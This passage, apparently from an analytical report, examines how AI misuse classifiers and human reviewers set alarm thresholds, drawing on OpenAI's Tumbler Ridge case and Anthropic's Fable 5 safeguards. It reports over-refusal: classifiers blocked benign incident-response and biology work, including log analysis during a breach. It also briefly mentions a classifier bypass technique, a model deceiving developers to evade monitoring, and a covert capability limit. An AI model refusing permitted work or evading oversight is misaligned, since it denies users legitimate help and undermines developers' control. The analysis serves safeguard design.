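Some of that evidence can come from the same account. An exchange that scores 3.5 has a likelihood ratio of about 400. If the detector's errors were independent, two such exchanges would together have a ratio of about 160,000, which is enough for a suspension. But errors on the same account are rarely independent. For example, a security consultant's harmless questions will all tend to score high for the same reason. A person who reads the conversation may notice that reason.

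### What frequent false alarms do to reviewers

People respond less to alarms that are usually false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. Most of the others responded to all of the alarms or to none. A reviewer who matched their response rate in this way at a precision of 0.5% would ignore nearly every alarm, although 0.5% is far below the range the study tested.

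False alarms can also do more damage than misses. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) had 32 students track a target while an automated aid watched a second display for faults. An aid prone to false alarms hurt the students' overall performance more than one prone to misses. It made them slower to act on alarms and less willing to trust the aid when it was silent.

Reviewers who open every alarm may still miss real incidents because they are so rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, so hasty responses probably caused many of the misses. A review tool should therefore make it easy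 to reopen a case.

Hospitals provide the largest counts of alarms. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded over 2.5 million in a month from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Experts reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled irregular heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital, where 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly if the same patient had set off many such alarms in the previous two hours. The study did not assign alarms at random, so busy shifts may explain part of the delay.

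Hospitals can remove many alarms without better sensors. A team at Boston Medical Center widened the heart-rate limits and silenced warnings that nobody acted on. These changes cut audible alarms on one unit from about 88,000 a week to 10,000. The team reported no harm to patients from missed alarms.

Company reviewers are probably most like the analysts in security operations centres, who watch corporate networks for attacks. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 of these analysts and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). Many of the alarms the analysts called false were "benign triggers", where the rule had correctly matched an event with a legitimate explanation. Analysts needed to know the organisation well to dismiss these. In a 2023 survey of 2,000 analysts by Vectra AI, teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of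 them. Vectra sells products that reduce alerts, so it benefits from high figures.

False alarms seemed to do less harm in two studies of working professionals. Faris Kokulu and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 analysts and managers in security operations centres, most of whom did not consider false alarms a major problem. They were more concerned about not being able to see everything on their networks. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of possible collisions, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more real ones or respond more slowly. But the controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and had often acted before the alert, and more than half of their alerts were real. Reviewers at an AI company get mostly false alarms and have no other view of the user, so their position is closer to that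 of the hospital nurses.

### How many reviewers the running example needs

Oil refineries and power stations have limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. EEMUA 191, a guide by a British-based association of plant operators, rates one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2 treats about 150 alarms a day as a comfortable load for each operator position and about 300 as the maximum. It also counts more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, and recommends that floods take up less than 1% of the time.

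The detector in the running example raises 10,046 alarms a day, or 7 a minute. At one alarm every ten minutes, a position that is staffed around the clock can handle 144 a day, so the company needs

10,046 ÷ 144 ≈ 70 positions

A week has 168 hours, so each position takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time employees, or 294 people in all before holidays and sick leave. At one alarm every five minutes, the company would need half as many.

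The comparison is rough because plant operators also have to run the plant, while reviewers only review. But an operator's alarm usually concerns one valve or pump, and a reviewer may have to read a conversation of many pages. If each review takes five minutes, a reviewer receiving alarms at the manageable limit has no time for anything else.

A reviewer who works eight-hour shifts and reads six alarms an hour would see a real incident about once every four and a half shifts. Real incidents would then be rarer than the tools people looked for in the hardest search by Wolfe and colleagues. If reviewers missed 30% of real incidents, the company would act on 32 of the 100 harmful exchanges a day instead of 46. Airports deal with the same problem by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners check. A company can similarly plant known incidents in the review queue, which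 keeps reviewers alert and measures how many incidents they miss.

### When a language model does the first review

A language model can read all 10,046 alarms in minutes, without the fatigue that false alarms cause in human reviewers. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, people would receive about 541 alarms a day, of which 41 would be real. Precision would rise from 0.5% to 7.6%, and the company would need four review positions instead of 70. But it would also miss 5 of the 46 harmful exchanges that the detector had caught.

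The published evidence on accuracy is uneven. In the test on difficult cases described earlier, most flags from the second stage of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor were false. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 labelled content about as well as moderators with light training, but worse than experienced ones. Today's models are much stronger, so that result is mainly a baseline. MagicSchool's second model dismissed nearly all the failures that the graders had flagged. This shows how much work such a review can save, but not how many of the dismissed failures were real.

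The savings are smaller if the reviewing model makes the same mistakes as the detector. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong in one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An exchange that fooled a detector built on one language model is therefore more likely than a typical exchange to fool another model.

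People still need to check what the model dismisses. In this example, it would dismiss 9,505 alarms a day, including 5 real ones. If staff read a random 1% of them, they would find a wrongly dismissed incident only about once every three weeks, so planted cases are again a faster test. A model's mistakes are also more systematic than a person's, because a badly worded instruction affects every similar alarm until someone changes it, while a tired reviewer affects only one shift.

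### What mistakes cost the user

A wrong refusal halfway through an agent's task can waste hours of work, and a fallback may avoid most of that loss. A suspension can also cut the user off from past conversations.

Even after an accurate reviewer checks every alarm, wrongful suspensions can outnumber correct ones. Suppose reviewers read all 10,046 daily alarms, each from a different account, and correctly clear 99% of the harmless exchanges and confirm 90% of the harmful ones. They would suspend about 100 innocent users and 41 guilty ones each day. A second reviewer who was equally accurate and made independent mistakes would reduce this to about 1 innocent user and 37 guilty ones. This would add little work, because the second reviewer would check only the 141 accounts that the first wanted to suspend.

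Appeals can reverse some of the remaining mistakes, and OpenAI reviews appeals against its enforcement decisions. But the number of successful appeals can understate the number of wrongful suspensions. If only 10 of the 100 innocent users appealed and all 10 won, the company would reverse 7% of its 141 suspensions, although 71% were wrong.

Kashmir Hill described a case where this went badly in *The New York Times* in 2022. A father in San Francisco took medical photos of his toddler for a doctor, and his phone backed them up to Google. Google's software flagged them as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. He lost years of emails and photos as well as his phone number.

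Human review also intrudes on the privacy of users who never learn of it. With 10,000 false alarms a day, staff would read 3.65 million harmless exchanges a year, many of them on subjects that people would not discuss with a stranger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company's reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These rules limit leaks, but a user may still object to anyone reading the conversation. An automated first review reduces the intrusion because people see far fewer harmless exchanges.

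### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that the user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts might signal real violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI told the newspaper that a referral to police required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it also weighs users' privacy and the distress that needless police contact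 can cause.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's reasons in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Reviewers had found a violation that justified a ban, but no credible and imminent planning. The alarm had gone off and people had read the conversation, so the decision depended on the threshold for the last step, and a more sensitive detector would not have changed it.

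The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT either. OpenAI had a system to recognise banned users who return, but the company discovered the shooter's second account only after police released the shooter's name.

OpenAI had relaxed its referral criteria before the shooting, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Under the new criteria, a conversation can justify a referral even if the user doesn't mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today, and promised to reassess the thresholds of its automated detectors periodically. The letter dates the change only to "several months ago", and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*).

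In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Global News, *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting police*, 2026). Victims and their families have since filed dozens of lawsuits. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision, according to the South Korean column *AI & LAW* (정 and 정, 2026). The company has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also lost its bid to keep the chat records sealed (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler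 Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). Those records should show how specific the threats were.

### Should companies tell the police more often?

The first argument for a lower threshold is the harm that a miss can cause, which here may have been eight deaths. The old requirement that a threat be imminent also ruled out early warnings almost by definition. It would have excluded a user who was eight months away from attacking, even though that left a long time to intervene.

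The police also knew things that OpenAI did not. They had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A conversation that looks ambiguous by itself could look much more serious to an officer who knew that history. Combining two detectors with different information has the same benefit, but the police can add what they know only if the company reports before it is certain.

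David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national minimum threshold because he doesn't trust companies to set their own when they face no consequences for failing to meet them. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, told The Logic that there were problems with OpenAI's protocols for assessing whether a threat was credible and imminent.

Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap in knowledge. People ask chatbots for help with crime novels, act out violent games and vent their anger, and the company sees only fragments of text. A legal duty to report would push companies to protect themselves by referring ambiguous cases to the police, who would have to find the missing context for each one. People who expected a police report might also stop discussing painful feelings with a chatbot. Emily Laidlaw, a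 specialist in cybersecurity law, told CKOM that the police lack the capacity to receive a report of every suspicion.

The low base rate of attackers supports this objection. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning an attack, and its review process refers 40 of them to the police, along with 1 in 100,000 of the other users. The police would receive 40 real reports and 5,000 false ones. If a lower threshold caught 5 more attackers but referred 3 in 100,000 of the other users, the police would receive 10,000 more false reports. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the police respond to a report. A quick check of police records does little harm, but an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can itself end in a death.

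*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a disputed case in which OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a Brazilian farmer. Police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers, and he spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is true, but if it is false, the man was jailed because of a false alarm that reviewers had already checked.

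The main uncertainty about Tumbler Ridge is how many other accounts looked just as worrying in June 2025. OpenAI could have referred five such accounts to the police with little downside, but if there were 5,000, a threshold low enough to include the shooter would have meant referring thousands of people who never attacked anyone. OpenAI has not published the number. Solomon said that the company would review its previously flagged cases under the new criteria, which would provide an estimate, but OpenAI did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

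The referral figures don't settle the question either. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, about two a day. Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, breakdown by country or count of arrests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of the year, or about 700 a day. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material they find, and possessing it is already a crime. A violent conversation usually isn't a crime, so the reviewer has to predict what the user will do.

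Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that governments should first require companies to publish their referral standards and yearly totals, and set common rules only if those standards prove too strict. The totals would supply some of the missing numbers, but without outcomes they would not show how many referrals were justified. Another proposal would send reports to an independent agency with trained threat assessors. Diab thinks this would reduce needless police contact, but notes that companies would still have to scan everyone's conversations. Laidlaw told 620 CKRM that a legal minimum would probably differ little from the policy OpenAI already had.

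OpenAI has added responses between a ban and a police report. Since July it has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations that fixate on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). A mistaken message to a parent does less damage than a mistaken police visit, so the threshold for sending one can be lower. But for an adult user, the company may have nobody to contact.

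### Alarms and legally reportable incidents

Few alarms become incidents that a company must report by law. An alarm is a prediction about one exchange, while AI reporting laws mostly concern harm that has already happened and that the AI system helped cause.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

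- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

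A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, which can be the police, within 24 hours. Of the four categories of incident, only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. The Tumbler Ridge conversations would probably not have qualified under any of them, either in June 2025 or after the shooting.

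Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. They must report a "serious incident", in which a system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

| Outcome | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
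| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread |

The provider must report sooner if it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is not automatically high-risk. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

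In the running example, a correct detection would not by itself make any of the 46 true alarms a day reportable. A company would have to connect the alarm to a death, an injury or another listed outcome, often weeks later and from outside information such as a news report. It can do so only if it has kept the exchange, which is a reason to set the logging threshold well below the others.

Both laws count their deadlines from when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, so the deadline may not start for incidents whose alarms nobody has read. The South Korean column describes a related problem in civil liability, where a company that actively screens conversations may carry more responsibility than one that never looked. In Canada, Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would regulate chatbots and create a digital safety commission, according to Torys'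 *Bill C-34* (2026). An Epoch Times opinion article, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, warns that vague duties and large penalties could make companies send false positives to the police to be safe. Under the cost rule, a penalty that applies only to misses lowers the company's best threshold, which harms the people the company wrongly reports.

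## Claude Fable 5: a threshold set low on purpose and then revised

Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was the most capable model the company had made generally available, and its skills in computer security and biology could have helped people do serious damage. Anthropic therefore added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and warned that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

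The effect of a false alarm depended on how people accessed the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the web, desktop and mobile apps switched to Opus automatically. Requests through Anthropic's API were blocked, with a reason given, unless the developer had set up a fallback.

### The safety margin

Anthropic wants its classifier to block computer security requests that are harmful or ambiguous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets the threshold low enough to also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

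A larger safety margin means a lower threshold, and the rule for weighing misses against false alarms gives two reasons to lower it here. A miss does more harm when the model is more capable, and a false alarm does less harm when it triggers a fallback instead of a refusal. In the running example, a company that would accept 1,000 false alarms to avoid one miss sets its threshold at 3.04. If misses become ten times as bad and false alarms a tenth as bad, it should accept 100,000. The threshold then falls to 1.5, and the detector catches 93% of harmful exchanges instead of 49%, but false alarms rise from 12,000 a day to 668,000.

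Anthropic's other reason was that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). This is a good argument, because a biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 got the same model they would have used if Anthropic had delayed Fable, while everyone else got Fable sooner. But it justifies the false alarms only for as long as the better classifier takes to build. The biology update came 59 days after the launch, which fits Anthropic's estimate.

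Anthropic also began storing all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to find and reduce the classifiers' false positives. This reduced privacy even for users whose requests never raised an alarm.

### What an average over sessions hides

An overall fallback rate is the average of the rates in different groups, weighted by each group's share of sessions. Suppose that 3% of sessions involve professional work in security or biology, and that fallbacks interrupt 90% of these sessions and 1% of all others. The overall rate is

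0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.01 ≈ 3.7%

which is within Anthropic's limit of 5%. A security analyst with 20 sessions a month would have 18 of them interrupted, while most other users would see one interruption every five months.

These shares are invented, but Anthropic's description implies a similar pattern. Anthropic set Fable 5 to fall back on most requests about biology and chemistry, so the fallback rate for biologists was high by design. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* makes the same point about security teams, whose sessions are not representative.

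The figure is also hard to compare with the rates Anthropic has published for its other classifiers, because those count queries rather than sessions. If flags are independent, a 5% rate per session equals about 0.05% per exchange in sessions of 100 exchanges, which matches the newer Constitutional Classifiers' rate, but about 0.5% per exchange in sessions of 10. The session figure also includes correct alarms, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm.

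### Blocked work in biology and security

Complaints began within days. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 passed the question of what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease) to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

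Anthropic had not meant to block such work. After the model's return in July, Anthropic published a list that sorts security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
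| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

A dual-use skill is one that both attackers and defenders need. A penetration tester breaks into a system with its owner's permission. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a security flaw.

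The best-documented false alarms occurred while Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in by an AI agent in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, on its own computers. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, in a follow-up report, as the models that had refused a large part of the work.

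Anthropic lists both log analysis and incident response as benign, so these were false alarms by its own standard. Falling back to Opus was of limited help because it also refused much of the work. No threshold could have solved the problem, because an attacker and an investigator may paste in exactly the same commands. If a piece of text is equally likely to come from either, its likelihood ratio is 1, and only information about the person or the purpose can tell them apart.

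*The Safety Penalty*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, retold the case in August without naming the models that refused. Talos says changing models delayed the response. Hugging Face does not say how long the delay lasted. It says AI let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

False alarms also had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

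The classifiers also distorted benchmark results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Blocking about 40% of the questions that the model would have answered correctly would explain the drop, if every blocked question counted as wrong. In a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, succeeded 88.4% of the time, while Fable 5 scored zero. However, Anthropic blocked flagged requests in its security tests of Fable 5. With the fallback on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. A benchmark score for a guarded model therefore means little unless the tester also reports what happened to flagged questions.

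### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another new safeguard, which limited its use for developing frontier language models. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might not match their models. Unlike the other classifiers, this one didn't notify users when it acted. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found the visible filters frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's principles, and called the hidden one the damaging part of the safety story.

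Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on June 10 that Anthropic had reversed the policy after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic updated the system card the next day. Like the other safeguards, this one now triggers a fallback to an Opus model, and it covers work such as building the systems that train very large models.

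Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's apology. Anthropic said that it had been able to launch quickly with very few false positives because it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, but that this "was the wrong tradeoff". It expected more false positives from the visible version while it improved the classifiers.

Visible notices involve a trade-off because they show people which requests set off the classifier and so help them learn where the boundary lies. Suppose the detector in the running example catches 75% of harmful exchanges at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that visible notices help users reduce its separation from 3 to 2.5. To keep catching 75%, the company would have to lower the threshold until the false-alarm rate reached 3.4%. Harmless users would then see 340,000 false alarms a day instead of 100,000.

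Nobody outside Anthropic could check the company's claim of very few false positives while the safeguard was hidden. A user who doesn't know that a classifier has acted can't report a mistake or rephrase the question. They may also assume the weaker answer is the model's best, which could spoil a research result. Hidden false alarms also look just like malfunctions, which makes complaints about quality harder to interpret. Visible notices let Anthropic collect reports of mistaken flags through its feedback buttons and an appeal form.

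### Three ways to reduce false alarms

Anthropic revised the visible classifiers three times between July and September:

| Date | Change | Effect on false alarms | Published evidence on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 | New classifier for cybersecurity | More during routine coding and debugging | Blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Rewritten rules and retrained classifier for biology | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No figure |
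| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with revised rules for cybersecurity | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session | Flags every harmful example in Anthropic's test |

A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, by building a classifier that separates harmful and harmless requests better, or by deciding that some requests it used to block are acceptable. In the running example, raising the threshold and improving the classifier compare as follows, starting from a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 75%:

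| Reduction in false alarms | Detection rate if only the threshold moves | Separation needed to keep detection at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 3.00 |
| 60% | 64% | 3.33 |
| 85% | 51% | 3.64 |

A published drop in false alarms could therefore come from a much better classifier or from one that misses nearly twice as many incidents, and readers can't know which without the detection rate.

### July: more false alarms for one technique

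In June, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's security classifiers. US export controls followed, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users from June 12 until July 1. Anthropic restored it with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests, but didn't say how many.

This improved detection of only a single technique. According to Anthropic, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, which weaker models could also do. If so, the new classifier prevented little harm while adding false alarms. Anthropic worked closely with the government on the fix, and the reassurance the fix provided may have mattered more than the incidents it would catch. A formula that counts only misses and false alarms leaves out that benefit.

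### August: fewer biology fallbacks

For the biology update, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in much more detail. It then created new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now answer most questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. The weaker model was now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so the remaining false alarms did less damage.

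Anthropic says it both moved the boundary towards the harmful end and made the classifier better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. The retraining suggests that the classifier did improve, since raising the threshold alone would not have required new data. But Anthropic says only that it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Without detection rates from before and after, we can't tell how much of the 85% came from each change.

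False alarms may have dropped by more than 85%, because the remaining fallbacks include requests that Anthropic still wants to block. Suppose 10 of every 100 original fallbacks were intended, and the new classifier still catches all 10. If 15 fallbacks remain, 5 are false alarms, down from 90, a drop of 94%.

### September: Fable 5.1

Press reports on Fable 5.1 repeated the 85% figure for biology. This seems to refer to the August improvement rather than a second one, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

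The 60% figure for cybersecurity was new, but news outlets differed on what it measured. tbreak reported about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session than on Fable 5, whereas MacRumors (2026) reported 60% fewer false positives. These measures differ because an intervention can be correct. The system card's text gives no percentage, but it says Anthropic expects significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

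Part of the drop came from a rule change. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for security flaws, which mostly helps defenders because they have the code. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which attackers usually find software. Allowing a whole category of requests removes the alarms those requests caused, even if the classifier is no better at ranking requests.

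The rules can't explain the whole reduction, because the classifier also blocked fewer requests that had always been on the benign list. Anthropic took security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and ran each model's safeguards on them. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5 did. The sampled sessions are probably easier than Fable's real traffic if people bring their hardest problems to the strongest model.

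Anthropic published more evidence on detection for this revision than for the others. The classifiers flagged every example in a test set of harmful requests. In another test, an automated attacker had up to 400 calls to complete a harmful security task, and it succeeded in 4.5% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5. Both results suggest that Anthropic did more than raise the threshold.

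A perfect score on the first test is weaker evidence than it looks. If the test examples are clear-cut, their scores lie far above any plausible threshold. At a separation of 6, raising the threshold enough to remove 60% of false alarms would lower the detection rate only from 99.99% to 99.96%, a difference an ordinary test set would not show. On subtler requests with a separation of 3, the same increase would lower detection from 75% to 64%. The automated attacks are a better check because the attacker searches for weak points, but they also measure the model's own refusals.

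The system card also says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable, apparently than Opus 5. The card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, but the August announcement counted harmless requests inside the safety margin as false positives. Under the narrower definition, a company could widen its margin and deliberately block more harmless requests without reporting more false positives. Counting interventions per session avoids this problem, since a user loses the better answer whatever the company calls the block.

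Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. The first stage of the security safeguards is a probe that reads the model's activations. These differ in a new model, so it requires new thresholds even if the rules stay the same.

### Whether defenders paid for nothing

Talos argues that safeguards such as Fable's slow down defenders but hardly affect attackers. A security team that relies on a commercial model loses time with every refusal, while an attacker can choose an open model that refuses much less, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Talos also says that open models have closed most of the reasoning gap that once made commercial models worth using despite their restrictions. In a later newsletter, *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Talos says it wants security teams to set their own guardrails and does not oppose guardrails in general.

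Anthropic replies that Fable can do things that no other widely available model can, and that the worst misuse could be catastrophic. Fable's classifiers are mainly meant to stop attackers from getting this extra help. In biology, the company points to a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active chemical or biological weapons programmes. One of its own tests shows how much the model can add. Biologists working with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 took 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Expert graders estimated that the plans would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

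Both sides are making claims about how bad a miss is. That depends on how much more harm an attacker can do with Fable than with the next best model, not on the total harm of the attack. Suppose a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms if attackers have no alternative. If an open model gives them 90% of the same help, a miss is only as bad as 1,000. The best threshold in the running example then rises from 2.27 to 3.04, and false alarms fall from 117,000 a day to 12,000. A threshold that was right in June could therefore be too low by December because other models have improved.

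For tasks like reading attack logs, the evidence favours Talos. Hugging Face used an open model for this work, so blocking it in Fable took no capability away from attackers. Anthropic has the stronger case on advanced exploits. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98.0% of the Firefox trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5, so access to the unguarded model would help an attacker who now has only Opus. That test doesn't include the open models that Talos mentions, and comparing Mythos with them would help more in choosing the right threshold than counting refusals again.

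Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. With one exception, the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or any Mythos-class model. The safeguards may have deterred or stopped attackers, but Fable was available for only about two months of that period, and the report can't include misuse that Anthropic never detected. Even if the safeguards worked perfectly, the cases would fit Talos's point that attackers use whichever model will help them, including Anthropic's older ones.

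### Different thresholds for verified users

A company that knows who is asking can set different thresholds for different people. The cost rule supports this because the best threshold depends on the base rate. If the general threshold is 2.27, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, and harmful requests are 100 times rarer among verified professionals, their threshold should be 3.80, with a false-alarm rate of 0.007%. It should be higher still if a false alarm does them more harm, as it does during an attack.

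At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 without the security safeguards to a small group of selected defenders and infrastructure providers in a programme called Project Glasswing. It planned separate access for biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the security ones still on. Keeping the security safeguards on limits what a dishonest or careless member can do, and a verified virologist has no obvious need to write exploits.

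Anthropic has since made these arrangements more systematic. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology. When Fable 5.1 came out, a Cyber Verification Program did the same for security work with Opus 5, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1. MacRumors reported that access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to US companies and individuals in these programmes, so many legitimate defenders elsewhere were still subject to the general threshold.

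Verification also changes the mix of requests that the general classifier screens. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 security requests, of which 10 are harmful. If the professionals behind 600 of the harmless requests move to a verified programme, 400 flagged requests remain, including the same 10 harmful ones, and precision rises from 1% to 2.5%. This makes the low general threshold easier to justify, although it becomes harder on professionals who have not applied or were rejected.

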